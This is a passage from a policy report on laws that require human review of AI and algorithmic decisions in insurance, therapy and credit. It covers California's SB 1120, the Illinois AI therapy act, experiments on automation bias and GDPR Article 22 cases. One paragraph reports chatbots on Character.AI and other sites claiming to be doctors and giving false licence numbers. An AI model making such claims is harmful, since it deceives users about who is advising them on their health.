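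SB 1120 forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A clinician who signs a batch without opening the files does none of this. By Cigna's own account, its doctors looked mainly at codes and a coverage policy, which probably would not satisfy SB 1120 either.

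The software has to meet conditions too. It must use the individual patient's information and can't base its result solely on data about a group. Insurers must review its performance periodically and let the state inspect it. The law applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system isn't AI. It also covers reviews after treatment, like Cigna's. But the law still lets software approve claims. Patients have little need for a human reviewer when the insurer pays, and automatic approvals leave clinicians more time for doubtful cases.

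An older provision of the same statute may discourage batch signing just as much. When an insurer refuses treatment in writing, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If a medical director refused 60,000 claims a month and one refusal in twenty led to a call, the director would get 3,000 calls a month, or about 140 every working day.

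SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and no limit on caseloads. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds neither. It mostly restates the statute and explains how federal discrimination rules apply. An insurer could therefore give its clinicians a one-paragraph AI summary of each patient's history and claim that they had reviewed the history itself. It is unclear whether reading a summary counts as review, and it probably shouldn't if the clinician can't easily open the underlying record. Clinicians who do read the record may still defer to the software.

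Regulators can penalize each failure, and a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime. But state insurance rules generally don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, so many workers don't benefit from SB 1120.

Other states have addressed the problem with different wording. NFP, an insurance broker, noted after the Cigna ruling that several legislatures were considering bills, and that a US Senate committee had linked AI claims software to a surge in refusals of care after hospital stays. Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 of 2025 prohibits refusals based solely on an AI algorithm, much like the French rule of 1978, which leaves room to argue that a quick signature is enough. Texas's Senate Bill 815 of the same year prohibits an automated system from making a refusal even in part. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since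 mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Arizona's wording fits the Cigna case best because it governs what the doctor does, although California's is more specific about what the doctor must consider.

### Illinois lists what AI may do in therapy

Illinois took a different approach with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025. Like Italy's Article 13, the act limits AI to supporting professional work, but it names specific tasks.

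| A therapist's use of AI | Rule in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Allowed, with written notice and consent if the therapist records or transcribes the session |
| Analysing anonymised data to track progress | Allowed if a licensed professional reviews it |
| Drafting recommendations and treatment plans | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves them |
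| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

Therapeutic communication includes giving guidance, discussing treatment goals, and offering empathy to someone in distress. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the permitted tools produce. For recorded sessions, the client must be told the specific purpose of the AI tool and expressly agree to it. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Italian clients receive only a description of the systems used.

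The Illinois and Italian laws can lead to opposite results. If a therapist lets AI write a complete treatment plan, reads it carefully and approves it, that is legal in Illinois but might breach Italy's requirement that the professional's own work prevail. If she wants software to search her session transcripts for signs of suicide risk, so that she can decide whether to call a client, this looks like ordinary support in Italy. The Illinois ban on detecting mental states probably forbids it, even though she would make every decision herself.

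A therapist can tell from the Illinois list that she may use AI for billing but may not give clients a chatbot to talk to between sessions. Italian lawyers can't be as certain whether their use of AI meets the prevalence requirement. The list also makes breaches easier to prove, because a chatbot's conversations with clients leave a record.

However, a list still leaves some cases unclear. If a client cries during a recorded session and the software writes "client appeared distressed" in the notes, it has performed a permitted task and arguably a forbidden one. Someone also has to amend a list when technology changes. The ban on detecting emotions would apply even to a system that recognised suicide risk better than any therapist, while a court could interpret a general standard to allow such a system.

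The list also doesn't solve the problem of decisions signed in seconds, as at Cigna. The act requires "review and approval" of a treatment plan but doesn't define review. A therapist who approved forty plans in a minute would have a weak defence, but the regulator would have to argue from the ordinary meaning of the word. Adding a list like California's of what a reviewer must consider would help.

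The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how professionals use AI don't cover psychiatrists. Read literally, another clause would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature can't have intended.

Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Its count is not limited to outright bans, but it includes only laws available on official sites. About eleven more states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which usually require the chatbot to disclose that it is AI and refer users in crisis to help. In September, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*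 (Ibarra, 2026) reported that a California bill by Senator Steve Padilla would allow AI to do administrative work and support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. California was not on Ruder's list two months later.

### Enforcement

Illinois's professional regulator, the IDFPR, can investigate suspected breaches and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* describes a process driven by public complaints. This will probably work better against products that upset their users than against ones they like, because someone who finds a chatbot comforting has no reason to report it. The law's clearest early effect came when Ash, an AI therapy provider, chose to block users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules.

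In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, after investigators found a chatbot there that claimed to be a doctor and gave a false medical licence number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes how a reporter then got chatbots on five other sites to make similar claims. A false licence number, like an invented court case, is easy to prove. But a company can avoid this kind of suit if its chatbot gives the same advice without claiming to have a licence.

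### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override much of this state law. In 2025 it dropped a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years, shortly before Illinois passed its act (DHInsights, *New Illinois law prevents AI from becoming your new therapist*, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the states' rules remain in force unless a court or Congress blocks them.

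Insurers also have an older argument, that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides these state laws. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect workplace health plans, but not laws that regulate insurance. In the Cigna case, the judge held that California's rule that only clinicians may issue denials falls within this exception. The rule changes the bargain between insurers and customers, because Californians can no longer accept decisions by software in return for a lower premium.

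That rule may also be safer than SB 1120 from a future ban on state AI laws, since it doesn't mention AI. A state that requires a competent person to examine the patient's history can defend the rule as ordinary regulation of insurance or medicine. The clauses on inspecting software would be more vulnerable to such a ban.

### Do these laws keep people from care?

SB 1120 still lets insurers approve claims automatically, so critics' objection that laws like these restrict access to care is weak against it. Human review of refusals costs money and may raise premiums a little, but it can help patients get coverage for treatment they needed.

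The objection is much stronger for therapy. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or needs to talk at three in the morning, may have no human alternative to a chatbot. Blocking Ash in Illinois didn't give its users a therapist. The suspicion of protectionism is also fair, since IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) presented the act as protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients. The press release also quotes the state's social workers' association, which welcomed the act as a win for "professional integrity".

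Defenders can reply that unsafe treatment isn't access to care, and that a person in crisis may be unable to tell a good chatbot from a dangerous one. The law also lets therapists use AI to see more people. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week and saves ten minutes of note-taking on each gains about four hours, enough for four more clients. That would help people on her waiting list, but not those who can't pay her.

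A harder problem for defenders is that the act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that comforts a user. People in Illinois who lose access to a specialised product can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot. The ban has made them worse off if the specialised product was safer, but has protected them from a false promise if it only looked safer because its maker called it therapy. Since this varies by product, a law that allowed a therapy chatbot once its maker had shown good results would work better than a ban on all of them.

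## What experiments show about people who check AI

California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to consider the patient's history before an insurer refuses treatment. This protects patients only if the clinician notices when the insurer's software is wrong. Researchers can test whether professionals notice errors by giving them deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The professionals usually catch some errors and miss many others, even with training and enough time.

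### The evidence before 2025

Green's 2022 journal article surveyed 41 policies that set oversight rules for government algorithms. In a passage quoted in *Humanwashing*, Green wrote that reliance on human oversight rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The research available at the time suggested that they mostly can't. Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that before using a particular algorithm, an agency would need evidence that people can oversee it.

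In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled over a hundred experiments in which people and AI worked on the same task. *Humanwashing* reports that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad.

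Later trials of doctors using language models found a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above doctors who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In one, GPT-4 helped doctors decide how to manage patients, but they took longer. In the other (Everett et al., 2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI reliably beats the AI alone.

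AI often helps professionals, but professionals using AI may do no better than the AI alone. Averages like these also don't measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, which is the situation oversight rules are mainly meant to address.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment described here. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

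The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, picked one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen person had done well. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

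The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system didn't remove the professionals' bias about nationality.

But these professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either system.

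The professionals rejected much of the advice but still adopted enough of its bias to reverse the direction of their discrimination. A high override rate may therefore not show that oversight is real. A bank whose staff rejected almost half of a system's recommendations would appear to have independent reviewers, but its decisions could still reproduce the system's discrimination.

A University of Washington experiment found more deference to AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and when they saw simulated AI advice with a racial bias, their choices mirrored that bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so little besides the advice distinguished them. The European professionals, by contrast, had strong views of their own about education, income and interviews. People may follow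 a system more closely when they have little other information, which would make thin case files dangerous.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

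*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice had no errors, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other cases. The drop was probably larger for doctors who read the advice, since some never opened it.

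The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but these doctors had already learned to be critical, and that didn't protect them. Every doctor in the trial took the course, however, so it may have prevented worse results.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how doctors change their minds. They built CORA, a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctors recorded an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

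With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and doctors switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them. They switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors couldn't reliably tell the difference. Lawyers who look up a citation without reading the case can make the same mistake.

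These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing. Confusing questions may have made doctors both misread the source and doubt themselves. But the result undermines the hope that showing people sources will make them check those sources properly.

### Why people approve wrong outputs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier theory that an effective overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct, and want to do the job properly. The law usually grants the power to intervene, but the experiments suggest several reasons why the other three conditions may not be met.

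One explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences their later judgement. A reviewer who starts from the system's answer may never form one independently. This probably affected some of the doctors in Pakistan, who could open the recommendation before thinking about the case. Anchoring can't explain the 17 reversals in the dermatology study, because those doctors had recorded the right answer before seeing the wrong advice, which they then found more convincing.

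Time pressure is easier to recognise. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Cigna's doctors allegedly had far less time. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more than many clinics allow, so a minimum review time wouldn't be enough by itself.

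Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer learns that approving its output is nearly always safe. Psychologists have long known that people searching images miss more targets when there are few to find. Most experiments don't reproduce this condition. In the Pakistan trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong, and a doctor who noticed one error had good reason to look for others. Office reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than doctors in a trial, though they have months to learn what mistakes a system tends to make.

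Incentives also affect how people review AI decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Disagreeing with a system can also be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. A loan officer who overrides a refusal usually has to explain why, and will get the blame if the borrower defaults. An officer who confirms a wrongful refusal can blame the software, and probably nobody will find out that the refusal was wrong.

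Some outputs are too complex to check. The dermatology study made checking unusually easy, because it left out questions for which CORA cited more than five passages and highlighted the relevant sentences in the rest. An agent's report on 600 contracts is much harder to review. Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily help. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

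### Loss of skill

Reviewers might also lose skill by doing less of the work without help. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so researchers could see how the doctors worked without it.

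Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced with 648 from afterwards, all performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the profession.

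If this drop is real and AI caused it, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. In the same period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used AI. AI appears to help when this rate is compared with the 22.4 per cent they found without it, but not when compared with the 28.4 per cent they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the value of AI for this reason.

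There are good reasons for caution, though. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may find less. The increase came partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. The patients also differed, although the later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Okumura and colleagues call another colonoscopy study a "reassuring signal" in their commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

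Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability, and it might be quicker to reverse. The distinction matters less for a law that relies on the doctor as a safeguard, because either way the doctor misses more while the formal arrangement looks unchanged.

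### How review can add errors

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Overriding correct outputs can do more damage when most outputs are correct, though discussions of rubber-stamping focus on the approval of wrong ones.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5 per cent wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches and fixes 40 per cent of the errors, and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct outputs. These rates are illustrative.

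- The system makes 50 errors and gets 950 cases right.
- The reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors, so 30 remain.
- The reviewer also overrides 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5 errors.
- The final result is 58.5 errors, or 5.85 per cent.

The review made the results worse, even though the reviewer correctly approved or overrode the output in about 94 per cent of cases. To avoid making the results worse, the reviewer would have to catch at least 57 per cent of the errors, or wrongly override no more than 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs.

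If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*). Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, meaning *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*). The table shows results for the same reviewer checking systems with different error rates.

| Errors by the system in 1,000 cases | Errors fixed | Errors added | Final errors |
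|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The reviewer helps when the system's error rate is above about 7 per cent and does harm when it is below that. A review process that was useful when an organisation introduced it could therefore start adding errors after the software is upgraded, even if the reviewers work exactly as they did before.

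We can do the same calculation with real answers from the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so they caught 34 per cent of CORA's errors. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or 10 per cent, mostly because they stuck to a wrong answer of their own.

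| Who answered | Wrong answers in 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

Doctors using CORA made 87 fewer errors than doctors alone, but 36 more than CORA alone. The second comparison is probably unfair to the doctors, because these were exam-style questions, and a doctor with a real patient would often know things that CORA didn't.

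Some errors are also much worse than others, so counting them isn't enough. In the example with 50 errors, the reviewer fixes 20 and adds 28.5, so the review is still worthwhile if a typical error they catch does at least one and a half times as much harm as one they introduce. The difference in harm may be larger under SB 1120, where clinicians need to see only proposed refusals. When they wrongly override one, the insurer pays for a treatment it could have refused, which is unlikely to hurt the patient much. A wrongful refusal may hurt the patient badly. So the case for review is stronger where the law sends only harmful decisions to a human.

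### When the system is better than the reviewer

The case against frequent overrides has become stronger as AI has improved. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, requesting information and tests step by step and debating the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches correctly diagnosed 36 per cent, according to the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

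If such a doctor reviewed the system's diagnoses and overrode it whenever they disagreed, the doctor could correct at most 17 of 100 hard cases, because the system would be right in the other 83. A doctor who was right in all 17 would be right in only 19 of those 83, and would overrule a correct diagnosis in 64. Every other combination that fits the two scores has a worse ratio of corrections to new errors. A rule that encouraged this doctor to trust their own judgement would hurt patients.

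The study used simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it didn't establish any effect on patients' outcomes. A doctor in a simulation can't see that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. The comparison also left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such difficult cases, a point 박 attributes to the technology site TechCrunch. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should give a better idea of how much these differences matter.

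The doctor can still be a useful reviewer, but this does change which overrides a hospital should want. A doctor who disagrees with a system this good because the case "feels like" something else will usually be wrong. But if the doctor knows that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, and the record shows the patient still taking it, the system's average accuracy is not grounds for dismissing the doctor's objection. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and they raise the similar possibility of basing overrides on factors that only humans can judge.

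Such a rule is hard to write because a reviewer can't always tell whether a hunch comes from prejudice or from something they noticed about the patient. A hospital could ask for the new fact behind each override and require a second opinion when there isn't one. This would slow down good hunches as well as bad ones, which seems acceptable when the system is much more accurate than the reviewer, but not when they are about equally accurate.

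### What improves checking

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the strongest direct test of a remedy, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The trial resembled the one in Pakistan. Doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging those of three other language models. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

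This is encouraging, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the traffic light. The researchers also planted the errors. Other models may spot planted errors fairly easily and still share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally, since companies train their models on similar material. A green light on a shared mistake would make the reviewer even less likely to question it.

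There is only limited evidence for the popular proposal that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's, which is meant to prevent anchoring. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved when the AI gave a second opinion, but they also improved when it went first. In the dermatology study, every doctor answered first, so it can't show whether doing so helped, and doctors still abandoned 17 right answers. A better argument for the practice is that it produces a record. An organisation that keeps the reviewer's first answer, the system's answer and the correct answer, once known, can calculate how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add. Without the first answer, it can't tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the system had any view of their own. However, the reviewer has to do the whole job each time, which removes most of the saving from using AI.

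Managers could measure reviewers with less effort by planting known errors in the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before they affect anyone. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 40 per cent, the estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who signs everything. Planting errors should also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. So far, though, the trials have used planted errors to study reviewers and have not tested whether the practice improves their work over time.

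The case for a second reviewer rests mostly on arithmetic. In the example with 1,000 cases, an override could require two reviewers to decide on it independently. If each catches 40 per cent of errors, both will catch 16 per cent, or 8 of the 50. Both will wrongly override fewer than one of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves about 43 errors, compared with 58.5 with one reviewer and 50 with none. If either reviewer could override alone, the total would rise to about 74. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but two people with the same training who look at the same screen will often make the same mistake.

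Selective review, in which people check only some of the outputs, has similar support. Some participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer they thought the AI graded badly, and felt better about this than about checking everything. The workshops didn't measure whether selective review worked. In the example, suppose the system can identify its 200 least certain cases and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer would fix 14 errors and add 5, leaving 41 in total, after doing a fifth of the work. Of those 41, 15 would be in the 800 cases nobody checked, including any errors the system made with great confidence. A sensible organisation would also check a random sample of those 800.

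Cheaper measures have produced smaller or less certain results. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of unconscious bias. Participants in the European experiment asked for better guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct. Feedback seems essential, because reviewers can't learn which of their doubts to trust if they never hear the outcome, but it is unavailable for many of the decisions these laws cover. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

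## European data protection law: when a person's part in a decision does not count

A reviewer who misses most of a system's errors may still have taken a real part in its decisions. Taking a real part matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can therefore avoid the article by involving a person, and regulators and courts have had to work out when that person's involvement doesn't count.

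### What Article 22 forbids and allows

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are all met. First, there must be a decision, which the Court interprets broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour. Third, it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

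The article is worded as a right, but the Court treats it as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The company must also tell people that it automates decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

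Hardly any of these rules apply if a person really made the decision. Suppose an online lender gets 2,000 applications a day. If a loan officer needs ten minutes for each, the lender needs about 42 officers working eight-hour days. With only three, it has about 43 seconds per application, which is enough time to sign but to do little else. If the law accepted those signatures as decisions, the lender would avoid the duties in Article 22 by employing three people to sign.

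| How the lender decides | Does Article 22 apply? | What a refused applicant can demand under it |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, under the contract or consent exception | Yes | Human intervention, a chance to give her side and contest the refusal, information about the logic |
| Software alone, with no exception | Yes, and the refusal is unlawful | An end to the practice, through a regulator or a court |
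| Officers who really decide | No | Nothing, though the GDPR's general rights remain |
| Officers who sign everything | Yes, if someone can show that they only sign | The same as if the software had decided alone |

Because a refused applicant can seldom show that the officers only sign, a lender has a good chance of getting away with it.

### What regulators count as involvement

European regulators tried to remove this advantage in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Human involvement must be meaningful and "not just a token act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of a Dutch case about Uber. The person must also have the authority and competence to change the outcome. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, has consistently stressed this.

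An experienced loan officer lacks the necessary authority if a manager must approve every reversal. A temporary worker who is allowed to reverse any decision probably lacks the competence. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, so an expert who sees only a score and a draft letter does not qualify.

In 2000, Bygrave proposed a similar reading of the older directive, under which a decision stays automated if a person merely puts their name to it.

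The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has since published a checklist on human intervention. According to DLA Piper, it covers training, decision logs, appeals, failure analysis, and staff's power to override or suspend a system. It doesn't bind private companies, but DLA Piper recommends that they use it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics, calculates the probability that the person will pay, and supplies this score to lenders and other businesses. A woman whom the Court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she thought were wrong.

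SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court had also found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low.

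The Court of Justice held that the score can itself be the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The Court said very little about the bank's employees and didn't examine whether a loan officer had read OQ's file. It spent only one paragraph on whether the decision was solely automated, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. It found that a decision had already been made without a human, so a later signature at the bank couldn't change that.

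In Baum and Laux's causal sense, a loan officer whose signature is needed for every refusal is in the loop. But they point out that their causal test doesn't settle whether a score is legally a decision. After SCHUFA, an officer can be a necessary step in the bank's process even though another company has already made the decision that matters in law.

This meant that SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful where banks relied heavily on it, unless one of the exceptions applied. Germany had a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was sufficient, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but specified that a national law authorising such decisions must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention and to challenge the result.

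### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment sets no threshold. The Court refers to a bank that "draws strongly" on a score, to a score with a "determining role", and to refusals in "almost all cases", but it doesn't explain whether these mean the same thing. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores is surely covered, but it's much less clear whether a bank that refuses 70 is.

A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a score influences decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 900 of those 970 without seeing the score, the score changed 70 outcomes. If they would have refused only 300, it changed 670. The refusal rate is 97 per cent either way. A careful officer will often reach the same result as an accurate score without relying on it. The bank could measure the score's influence by hiding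 it from officers for a sample of files, but it has little reason to run a test that might count against it.

A low rate of agreement can also mislead. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a court that looked only at how often people disagreed with the system would probably have found no strong reliance on it, even though the biased system had changed who got the job or the loan.

The test also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on what its customers do. SCHUFA could send the same score to two banks, one that nearly always follows it and another that treats it as one factor among ten. The score would be an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second. A scoring company might ask its customers to promise that they don't rely strongly on the score, but such a promise is weak evidence of what they actually do.

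The Court's reasoning should extend beyond credit. A company that ranks job applicants for employers might itself be making automated decisions if the employers nearly always reject people with low rankings. But the case before the Court involved three parties. When one company runs the software and also employs the reviewers, there is no other company's score to treat as the decision, so a court has to examine what the reviewers contributed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this eight months before SCHUFA.

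### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached those decisions. Uber replied that the decisions weren't solely automated, because one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each signal of possible fraud.

The lower court had accepted Uber's argument about human review, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". This was one of three linked rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola (Turner, 2023).

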